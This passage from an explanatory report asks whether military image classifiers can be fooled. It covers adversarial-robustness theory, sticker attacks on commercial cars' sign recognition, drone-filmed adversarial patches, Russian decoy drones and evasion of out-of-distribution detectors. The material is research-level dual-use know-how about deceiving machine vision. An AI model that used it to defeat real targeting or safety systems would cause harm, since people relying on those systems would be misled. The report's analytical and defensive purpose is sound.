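The noise in each number follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ. A simple classifier multiplies each number in a new image by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total. The weights are the average of the training examples, after reversing the sign of those from class −1.

To illustrate, error rates can be calculated from the model for d = 10,000, as in an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with every entry of θ equal to 1 or −1. If σ = 10, the noise in each pixel is ten times the signal, so one pixel is almost useless, but 10,000 together are informative. After a single training example, the classifier mislabels about 16% of new images. With σ = 6, it would mislabel fewer than 1%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is generally enough for an error of 1% or less if the noise is low enough.

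Now suppose an attacker who knows the weights may change each pixel by up to ε = 0.25, a fortieth of the noise (σ = 10). The attacker pushes every pixel in whichever direction moves the total towards the wrong answer. The signal contributes about 10,000 to the total on average, while the pushes take away ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, or about 20,000. The error rises from 16% to about 84%. After one example the weights are mostly noise, and the attacker exploits these large, meaningless weights. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 10 to 2. The pushes then take away only about 4,500, and the error under attack falls below 1%.

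*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many examples are enough for robustness as the number of pixels, d, grows. In a version of the model where one example keeps the ordinary error to a third or less, 4ε²√d examples are enough when d is large, where ε is the most an attacker can change each pixel. With ε = 0.25 this is √d/4, or 25 examples for 10,000 pixels and 250 for a million, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

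Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than roughly ε²√d/log d examples, no learning method does appreciably better than guessing under attack. This lower bound holds even if the attacker uses one fixed alteration per class instead of tailoring it to each image. Carmon and colleagues give the bound as ε²√d/(8 log d), which for ε = 0.25 exceeds a single example only when d is above about four million. For MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR images, at 128 by 128 pixels, d is only 16,384. The theorem therefore establishes how the need for data grows, but it can't be used to work out how many radar images to collect.

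Some kinds of data do not have this problem. If every pixel is either black or white, a classifier can undo any small change by rounding each pixel back to its original value, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that such a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Radar images contain many shades of grey, so they probably behave more like the photographs. A network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 fitted its training images almost perfectly even when they were attacked, but it labelled only 47% of new images correctly under attack, compared with about 87% without.

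Later theoretical results are mixed. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) finds that simple linear classifiers can need extra data to resist attacks even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) covers harder problems, in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with input size. By contrast, the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) includes settings where the upper limit on the data needed is the same with and without an attacker.

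Carmon and colleagues prove that in the Gaussian model the extra examples need no labels, because a classifier trained on a few labelled images can label the rest well enough. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised accuracy under attack to 62.5%, from 55.4% for the best comparable method without them. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (2022) extends the idea beyond the Gaussian model, though the total number of images needed stays the same.

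This should suit armed forces, which have far more footage than labels. But the footage has to be relevant. If only half of it concerns the classes in question, the Gaussian model requires four times as much. These results also all concern small alterations to familiar kinds of image, so they do not cover camouflage nets or rubber tanks.

### Simulation, augmentation and broad pretraining

Simulation is the most promising way to address the shortage of data. In 2026, Camus and colleagues trained classifiers without any real radar images, and these still identified 86% to 87% of the real MSTAR vehicles. The 2025 paper, which combined two simulators with different simplifications, reached almost 88%. Both papers used ordinary 3D models from the internet and randomly varied the background from image to image. A classifier trained this way could not have learned which vehicle stood on which patch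 of MSTAR's grass, so its 87% is better evidence that it recognises vehicles than the 99% of a classifier trained on MSTAR itself.

The result may not hold when the simulation matches the real sensor less closely. The simulated radar pointed down at 16 to 18 degrees and the real one at 15, and the simulation copied the real sensor's resolution and noise. An earlier method by another group scored almost 95% on real images after training on simulated ones, but its score fell to 66% when Camus and colleagues made the conditions slightly less favourable.

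Simulation could also supply examples of deception that real data lack. Engineers could add nets, false turrets and inflatable tanks to the 3D models and generate thousands of labelled images of each. They would need to know how each material reflects radar, and they could include only tricks they had already seen or thought of.

A cheaper approach is augmentation, in which engineers alter the images they already have, for example by flipping them or pasting the vehicles onto other ground, so that the old shortcuts stop working. Li and colleagues tried evening out the brightness of the ground relative to the vehicle. The networks then relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still picked up its texture. Shaya's target-only training removed most of the ground but recovered only 8 points on new scenes. Carmon and colleagues found that two popular augmentation schemes gave essentially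 no benefit against calculated alterations, although both improved ordinary accuracy.

The remaining option is a foundation model, a large network that learns from a broad collection of images and is then adapted to a particular task. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) predicts that such models will generalise across scenes by combining radar data from many sources. SARATR-X is an early example. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. In Liu and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was 89.2% when the radar band changed, which suggests that the broad training helped somewhat. Its accuracy was only 19.5% on new scenes and 26.4% on vehicles seen from new directions.

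Shaya found that SARATR-X relied on the background more than the network that had learned from photographs. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, while the other network scored 73.3% and 63.3%. The two networks scored almost equally on full images, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference. Learning to fill in hidden patches of radar images may teach a network a lot about terrain texture, but Shaya has not tested this explanation.

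Results from one foundation model with one training recipe can't establish what broad pretraining will achieve. On new scenes, SARATR-X did worse than the photograph-trained network in Shaya's test but better in Liu and colleagues', so even the ranking depends on the recipe. Its 180,000 training images are also not very broad, though they are close to the limit of what is public. Liu and colleagues found fewer than 200,000 usable samples in the existing public sets, and most were ships. A government with its own archive could train on far more images. That would probably help with unfamiliar ground and angles, but an enemy's deceptions would be labelled correctly in the archive only where somebody had already recognised them.

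## How well deception has worked in tests and in war

The third step of the argument is that a deceiver chooses what the sensor will receive after studying the system. The danger depends on how much study this takes and whether the resulting tricks work outdoors. Zhang and colleagues examined both questions in their 2022 study for the US Department of Defense. In their scenario, one side searches for a valuable enemy vehicle using cameras, radar and intercepted communications. It collects far more material than people can examine, so software searches the material and people review what it flags. The other side wants the software to miss the vehicle.

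### How much an attacker needs to know

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much knowledge of a classifier helps an attacker using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that Schmidt and colleagues also used in their robustness experiments. A simple classifier labelled 73% of the unaltered test images correctly. Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial examples for each of five levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker without the real classifier had to build a substitute, make images that fooled it, and hope that they would also fool the real one.

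| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the classifier's internal numbers | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Complete secrecy raised the defender's accuracy by only ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues still advise armed forces to protect their training data and internal numbers, but on this evidence secrecy is a weak defence.

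The result may not carry over to military imagery. Zhang and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 images are very alike. An attacker who collects a separate set therefore ends up with much the same data as the defender. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to make the two sets differ, accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%. Two armies' radar archives probably differ more than those two sets did. The test also used a small classifier, chosen because it was quick to train.

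A bigger limitation of the experiment is that the attacker could change every pixel of the image. Outside the laboratory, an attacker would usually have to break into the defender's computer network to do that, and an intruder with that access could do more harm in other ways. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can fool a classifier while knowing little about it, but not how easily the attacker could feed it an altered image.

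Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences. In the first, they split the training data into three parts and trained a classifier on each, so that two would be in reserve if an enemy stole the one in use. Each classifier had less training data and scored only 10% to 12% under attack, while a classifier trained on all the data had scored 18% under the same attack. In the second, they scrambled the pixels in a way the attacker could not copy, which made the attacks much less effective but cut ordinary accuracy by 20%.

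### Printed patches and a Jeep in the desert

To test adversarial patches on a real vehicle, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In some runs, they attached printed patches to the Jeep or laid them along its route. The test favoured the attacker, who had complete knowledge of the three object detectors that analysed the video. When the team added the patches digitally to existing images, detection fell to nearly zero.

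The printed patches had much less effect. In sample images from about 100 feet, two of the object detectors detected the Jeep as two separate objects. This error hardly hides the Jeep, since a reviewer would still get a flag in the right place. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns, and the effect disappeared.

Surveillance aircraft fly much higher than the drone did, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to affect their images. They also calculate that a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would still fail once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, which is often enough for software to track the vehicle. They acknowledge that this assumes errors in successive frames are independent. In practice, a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, which shows almost the same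 view, so the gaps between correct detections could be much longer.

The flights were a rough test. None of the object detectors had a class for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The height limit is also less reassuring for small attack drones, because they fly right up to the target, and a patch might start to work in the last moments of the approach.

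Zhang and colleagues simulated radar reflectors, which show up as bright spots. Their model scored 57 out of 100 at finding and identifying vehicles in large scenes without reflectors. The score fell to 32 with a reflector on each vehicle, but reflectors scattered at random made no difference. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56. Reflectors are also a poor way to hide something because bright spots attract attention.

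The retraining worked because the defender knew exactly which trick to train on. Zhang and colleagues expect deploying a software fix to take hours once it is ready, and retraining personnel to take weeks. They say the time needed to notice the attack is highly variable and depends partly on luck. When hiding succeeds, the system flags nothing, so defenders may have no reason to investigate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples made to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that ordinary methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective. The only direct comparison is in audio. A program identified speakers correctly in 82% of voice clips, but in only 70% under a calculated attack, 56% when static was added and 32% when the sampling rate was lowered. The calculated attack was at a slight disadvantage because it was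 designed to fool transcription software rather than speaker identification. For images, Zhang and colleagues offer arguments but no measurements. They argue, for example, that someone who can transmit false signals into a radar image can also fool human analysts, and so has no reason to fool only the software.

Zhang and colleagues also could not reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked. But their favourable verdict covers only hiding. They left decoys for later work because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference.

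### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Tests on civilian cars give better evidence of how published attacks perform against finished products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, in which altered signs consistently fooled one car in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general.

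Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs (one did both), so there were five functions to attack. The team reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign with stickers and prepared two versions of each, giving 30 combinations. They ran each combination three times, without inside knowledge of the cars' software.

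Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked every time, both against the stop sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar academic models. Those earlier figures were also poor predictors of which attack would work. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while one of the two successes came from a method with a published rate of 18.9%.

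The 6.7% rate applies to an attacker who has to guess. An attacker who could rent the vulnerable model and practise on it would keep only the two versions that worked. An enemy in war can rarely practise on the system it wants to deceive, unless it captures one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the rate is low partly because many cars keep signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Stickers meant to hide a sign from such a car have to work at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas a false sign has to work only once.

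Suppose a trick works with probability p at each of n moments, independently. Hiding something requires the trick to work every time, which has probability pⁿ, while showing something false requires it to work at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.5 and n is 10, hiding succeeds 0.1% of the time and showing something false succeeds 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.9, the trick still hides a sign on only 35% of drives. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model completely.

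Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that failed to detect the stop sign had it. The tests also took place at 5 miles per hour, on sunny afternoons, on the roof of an empty car park. On the real cars, Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs, so the advantage they calculated for false signs has not been measured on the road.

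The calculation still helps to explain the result from the desert. A system that looks repeatedly and remembers what it saw is hard to hide from, because it needs only one good look to find a target. The same design makes decoys more effective, because one mistaken look is enough unless a later look can correct it. RAND's encouraging conclusion about hiding therefore offers little reassurance to a defender who faces many decoys.

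### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia has used decoys in large numbers since 2024. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes the two main types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both return a radar echo so similar to that of the Shahed, an armed long-range drone, that defenders treat them as threats.

Decoys made up more than half of the drones launched at Ukraine in late 2024, according to the Associated Press' *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys*. In February 2025, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, Colonel Yurii Ihnat, put the share at half (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). The share has since fallen somewhat. Anokhin counts 5,131 launches in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones, so about 40% were decoys (2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type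 UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) estimates 30% to 40% for the following spring.

Russia's Gerbera decoys are meant to make the defender waste ammunition. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the cost of a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed-136 at $50,000 to $70,000. A Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars, according to Maurin, so firing one at a Gerbera costs the defender at least a hundred times what the decoy cost Russia. Ukraine has responded by building cheaper interceptors, such as the Sting drone, which costs about $2,500, roughly the same as a Gerbera.

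Defenders knew that many of the drones were fakes but could not tell which ones. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses deadly thermobaric drones alongside decoys against Ukraine* (2024), Ihnat describes an incoming drone as "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. If armed drones and decoys produce the same radar track, the track does not change the odds that a drone is armed, as with the trucks by the river. When 40% of the drones are decoys, each track has a 60% chance of being an armed drone, and a crew defending a power station will fire at it.

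To achieve this, the designers had to know what a radar measures and how a Shahed appears on it, but they did not need to know anything about a classifier. A deceiver therefore does not always need everything that the third step of the argument requires, because studying the sensor can be enough.

The decoys' effect is harder to establish. In Anokhin's figures, the share of all launched drones that hit something rose from about 3% in January and February 2025 to 17% in December. Decoys can't explain that rise, because their share was higher at the start of the year than at the end. Anokhin attributes it to shorter flights, antennas that resist jamming, live video links and, above all, the constant large numbers of drones, which use up air defences. Decoys add to those numbers, but the figures don't measure their effect separately.

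In one week of November 2026, Ukraine still neutralised 91% of the slower drones, those without jet engines, and shot down 77% of the jet-powered Shaheds, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. Decoys would harm Ukraine mainly by using up its interceptors, which these percentages don't measure.

The distinction between decoys and weapons has also become less clear. Anokhin notes that some decoys carried small munitions or filmed the ground below. Rushton (2026) reports in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* that in November 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence described the Gerbera-2, which carries a 25-kilogram warhead and can fly 1,200 kilometres. If the new version looks similar, a classifier trained on older Gerberas to tell harmless drones from armed ones could correctly identify it as a Gerbera but wrongly treat it as harmless.

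### What has fooled a learned classifier?

Much of the deception in the war in Ukraine has targeted people. In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices. Robotic vehicles then attacked elsewhere and took part of a trench. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes the attack as a milestone in robotic warfare, but the loudspeakers were meant to mislead Russian soldiers.

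Maurin, who served with Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk, took part in a similar ruse in January 2025. Maurin's unit did not know who held a particular trench, but knew that the Russians were listening to its radio. Maurin radioed the command post, pretending to be in the trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone's heat camera showed two soldiers, apparently with a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check. Their reaction to the false call revealed who held the trench.

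The decoy drones misled the people who had to act on what radar showed them. Ihnat's account of speed, direction and altitude involves no learned classifier. Associated Press reported that sharpshooters and electronics experts also could not tell the armed drones from the decoys in flight. These reports are not evidence of whether a classifier with a good camera would have done better or worse.

The best-known case that may involve a classifier is Russia's use of car tyres on its bombers. Satellite images from 2023 showed tyres laid across the wings of Tu-95s at the Engels air base. Some observers took them for crude protection against drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered a different explanation, saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above when it has tyres on its wings. This is plausible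 because classifiers depend heavily on the conditions in their training images. It would be a case of repackaging aimed at a machine, since a person still sees a bomber. But Moore's remark is not a test result, and it does not establish that any weapon missed a bomber because of the tyres.

China's army has made deceiving AI part of its doctrine. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a concept called "counter-AI warfare", which targets data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and planting corrupted examples. Attacks on algorithms use inputs made to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that keep the enemy's computers busy.

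In a night exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, one side fired on what looked like the other's artillery and seemed to destroy it. The exercise controllers then announced that the attackers had lost more than half of their own firing units. The opposing commander said decoy guns and imitation signals had misled the attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and that the attackers had revealed their own positions by firing.

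This is closer to a case of a deceived classifier than anything reported from Ukraine, but it happened in an exercise, and the explanation came from the winning commander. It is unclear from the account how much the AI contributed, as opposed to the sensors and the people using them. If the decoy guns produced convincing signals, human analysts without any AI might have made the same mistake.

China's army also seems to expect such tricks to work against its own forces. Defense One reports that a drone regiment began mixing real and fake targets into its drills in August 2023. The army's newspaper has warned commanders against depending too much on technology, and recommends exercises in which officers practise overruling bad advice from a machine. Chinese companies sell camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor at once, and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.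 These measures show that planners take the weakness seriously, but not how often deception succeeds.

The strongest evidence that physical tricks can fool a learned classifier outside the laboratory therefore comes from road signs, where Wang and colleagues could repeat the test and count the failures. The story of Marines evading DARPA's robot is weaker evidence because it depends on one participant's memory.

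Maurin calls the effect of decoys on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", despite having a commercial reason to claim more as the founder of a company that develops decoys. Maurin hypothesises that a new kind of fake will work best when an opponent first meets it, and that a classifier trained on confirmed examples will recognise it later. Another of Maurin's hypotheses is that even a decoy the system rejects might use up an analyst's attention or some computing capacity.

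The lack of confirmed wartime cases is only weak evidence that classifiers resist deception. An army with a working trick has good reason to keep it secret, and its opponent may not know what its own classifier missed.

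## Can a classifier notice an unfamiliar input?

A classifier that could detect inputs unlike its training data might expose a trick that nobody had thought of. An ordinary classifier can't do this because it has to choose one of its classes. This is why Shaya's networks assigned steep-angle images of vehicles to the wrong types when their training data showed only those other types from a steep angle. Researchers therefore add a second calculation, called out-of-distribution detection, which scores how familiar each input looks and flags the least familiar. An out-of-distribution input, such as an image of an object that belongs to none of the classes, comes from a different source than the training data.

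### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a starting point for others to beat. If p_k is the softmax confidence for class *k*, the score is the largest of them:

S(x) = max p_k.

The truck in the earlier softmax example was classified with a confidence of 0.84, so it passes as familiar if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9.

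A classifier's confidence, taken at face value, is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. But its confidence was usually higher on real digits, so confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the AUROC was 0.95 when the unfamiliar images were photographs of scenes.

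Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 10, 8 and 7 give the same 0.84 as 3, 1 and 0, even though the first image matched every class much more strongly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. In its simplest form, the energy of an image with raw scores z_k is

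E(x) = −log Σ e^(z_k).

Lower energy means a more familiar image, because training tends to lower the energy of the training images. For raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, the sum of the exponentials is 20.1 + 2.7 + 1 = 23.8, and the energy is −3.17. Scores of 10, 8 and 7 give the same confidence but an energy of −10.17. In a real example, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

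Liu and colleagues compared the confidence and energy scores on six sets of unfamiliar images, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. With the energy score, 33% of unfamiliar images also passed, compared with 51% with confidence. However, AUROC was lower with energy on two of the six sets.

The third method looks at the classifier's features instead of its raw scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features μ_c of each class *c* in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. An image with features f(x) then has a squared Mahalanobis distance from its nearest class of

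D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

If the features vary independently, we calculate the squared distance by dividing each feature's difference from the average by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. Suppose trucks average 5 on one feature and 2 on another, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image with features (7, 2) has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, while one with features (5, 4) has (2/0.5)² = 16. Both are two units from the average truck, but the second is much more unusual because trucks vary less on the second feature.

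Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of house numbers, again letting 95% of familiar images pass. Confidence flagged 32% of the house numbers and Mahalanobis distance flagged 55%. The Mahalanobis figure rose to 96% when they combined features from several layers of the network and slightly adjusted each image before scoring it.

No scoring method has performed best overall. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the leading methods change with the type of network and with how different the unfamiliar images are. They also built a program that recommends a shortlist of methods from the geometry of a network's features, without seeing any unfamiliar images. On a network design that the program had not trained on, the gap between the best method on its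 shortlist and the best available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single method. An armed force would still have to choose from the shortlist without knowing which deception it will face.

### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better score can't solve the underlying problem. Confidence and energy measure the network's uncertainty about which class to pick, and Mahalanobis distance measures how atypical the features are. None of these scores measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution, and an unfamiliar object can produce a confident label and ordinary features.

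They demonstrated this with a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which classified about 95% of new images of those three correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had only needed to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so nothing in training had rewarded it for learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Training a network to tell tanks from trucks and bushes likewise doesn't reward it for learning what distinguishes a tank from a rubber copy.

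Li and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from the features themselves by using what they call an oracle. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and extracted the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups, using labels that a real system never has in advance, and tested it on held-back images. If even the oracle can't separate the groups, the features don't capture the difference, so Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as error that no feature-based method can remove. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle could only draw a flat boundary between the groups and a curved one might separate them better. But a method that has never seen the unfamiliar images is unlikely to find a curved boundary that does.

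A second source of error is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best exposed one unfamiliar set, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, but detection of other sets got worse. A defender would therefore need to know what the deceiver was going to show in order to choose the right features.

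Larger models reduce these errors, but slowly. The largest one tested was trained on internet-scale data, yet its oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on the hardest set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the confidence score also accepted 56% of the unfamiliar images in that set, and the energy score accepted 47%. More data from the familiar classes can even worsen methods that measure a network's uncertainty about its own parameters, because that uncertainty shrinks as training data grows, whether or not unfamiliar objects exist.

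Another approach is outlier training, in which engineers train the network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection on most of the sets that Li and colleagues tried. But it also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions, such as blurred or noisy photographs, so a military system trained this way would make more mistakes in bad weather.

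Engineers could instead add a class for "anything else", but this has the same weakness as the decoy class discussed earlier. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognised bottles and cans as belonging to neither class, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

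Generative models learn how probable each input is, rather than how to separate classes. This looks more promising, but an improbable input can still come from the familiar source. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers contains no information about where the unfamiliar ones lie. It scores −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 probably isn't. Its scores give an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92 because it ranks larger numbers as less probable.

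Li and colleagues found similar problems with images. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at flagging photographs of plants and animals from another collection but failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately even though it had not been trained on them.

### When novelty can be learned at all

These failures could be faults of particular methods. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies whether any program could learn the task from familiar examples alone. The task counts as learnable if the program's error approaches the lowest that its set of possible rules allows as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

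Fang and colleagues prove that a classifier can't learn to notice unfamiliar inputs if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar sources is possible. This is because the sources can overlap, so the same image could come from either one. The right response then depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which can't be learned from familiar examples. The identical images of trucks by the river raised the same difficulty.

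Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs might lie. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every case without overlap. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, only one percentage point below the error of a program that never flags anything. The proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that limiting the complexity of the candidate rules would be enough if one of them was perfect.

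Fang and colleagues do prove that a large enough neural network of a common type can learn the task if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet the second condition, but the number of possible 128 by 128 pixel radar images with 256 shades of grey has more than 39,000 digits. The theorem therefore gives little practical reassurance about how many examples a network would need.

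Garov and Chaudhuri find more useful conditions by distinguishing two kinds of success. In the first, a program is certain to succeed eventually. The second also requires that some fixed number of examples be enough in every case.

| What is known in advance | Will a program eventually succeed? | Is there a fixed number of examples that is always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | Not always | Not always |
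| They are at least a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size |
| They never overlap, and the probability of one kind changes only gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |

A simple method works in the second case. The program draws a ball around each training example, with a radius equal to the known distance, and flags everything outside the balls. No unfamiliar input can fall inside a ball, and with enough examples the balls cover nearly all familiar inputs. The third case matters because it allows unfamiliar inputs to lie close to familiar ones, which Fang and colleagues had left as an open theoretical question.

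Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work in practice because real data have convenient properties like these. Nobody has shown that military images have them, and a deceiver has reason to make sure they don't. For example, painting a truck to match the ground reduces the distance between an image of the truck and an image of empty ground.

### Where the scores are useful

The theorems concern guarantees, and a method without one can still help a defender. Methods have reached AUROCs of 0.90 and above on many benchmarks, and a score that measures the wrong thing can be useful as long as strange objects usually make a network unsure. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well and that training on many classes generally helps.

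The methods also require little computation. Confidence and energy use only the raw scores the classifier has already computed. Mahalanobis distance requires some averages from the training data and a short calculation for each image. None requires retraining the classifier, so a drone that already runs a classifier could probably add one of these scores with little delay.

Such a score might catch a crude deception, such as a jammed image full of static, a badly made dummy, or a garish pattern unlike anything in the training data. That would force the deceiver to spend more time and money. The benchmarks don't measure this benefit directly, because their unfamiliar images are mostly ordinary photographs, textures and digits that nobody made to deceive.

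### A deceiver who aims for the typical

A benchmark average gives some idea of how often a detector will flag an input that happens to be unfamiliar, such as a new type of harvester. It is a poor guide to how well the detector will catch deception, because a deceiver can look for inputs that score as familiar and show only those, just as they could park every truck at the one angle a classifier misreads.

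In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) measured how much difference this makes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, a similar set with different classes, as the unfamiliar images. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker could make unfamiliar images look familiar, familiar images look unfamiliar, or both. The table compares ordinary outlier training with HALO, which also trains the network on altered images of both kinds.

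| Images the attacker altered | AUROC with outlier training | AUROC with HALO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.906 | 0.834 |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.002 | 0.675 |
| Familiar images | 0.004 | 0.669 |
| Both | 0.000 | 0.489 |

An AUROC of 0.002 is far worse than chance and means that altered unfamiliar images nearly always scored as more typical than genuine familiar ones. HALO recovered much of the loss, but it reduced performance when there was no attack and fell to about chance when the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. It performed better under attack when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.874 on altered close-ups of textures.

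Other work supports both parts of this result. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) had already shown that classic scoring methods could fail when no pixel changed by more than one brightness level. *RODEO* (2025), another method trained to resist such attacks, had an average AUROC of 0.874 on CIFAR-10 without an attack and about 0.70 under the strongest attacks. It still reached 0.856 against an attacker without inside knowledge, so secrecy helped it more than it helped the small classifier that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

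All these attackers could alter every pixel, which an enemy in the field can't do, so the results don't show that a painted tank can bring AUROC down to 0.002. But physical deceivers can look typical in other ways, as the captured B-17s and the Gerbera decoys did. If a system used only radar echoes and was well trained on Shaheds, its novelty score should rate a Gerbera as familiar too. Better masking or mimicry leaves less for a novelty score to detect, so the method works best against the least skilled opponents.

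### When the unfamiliar input is innocent

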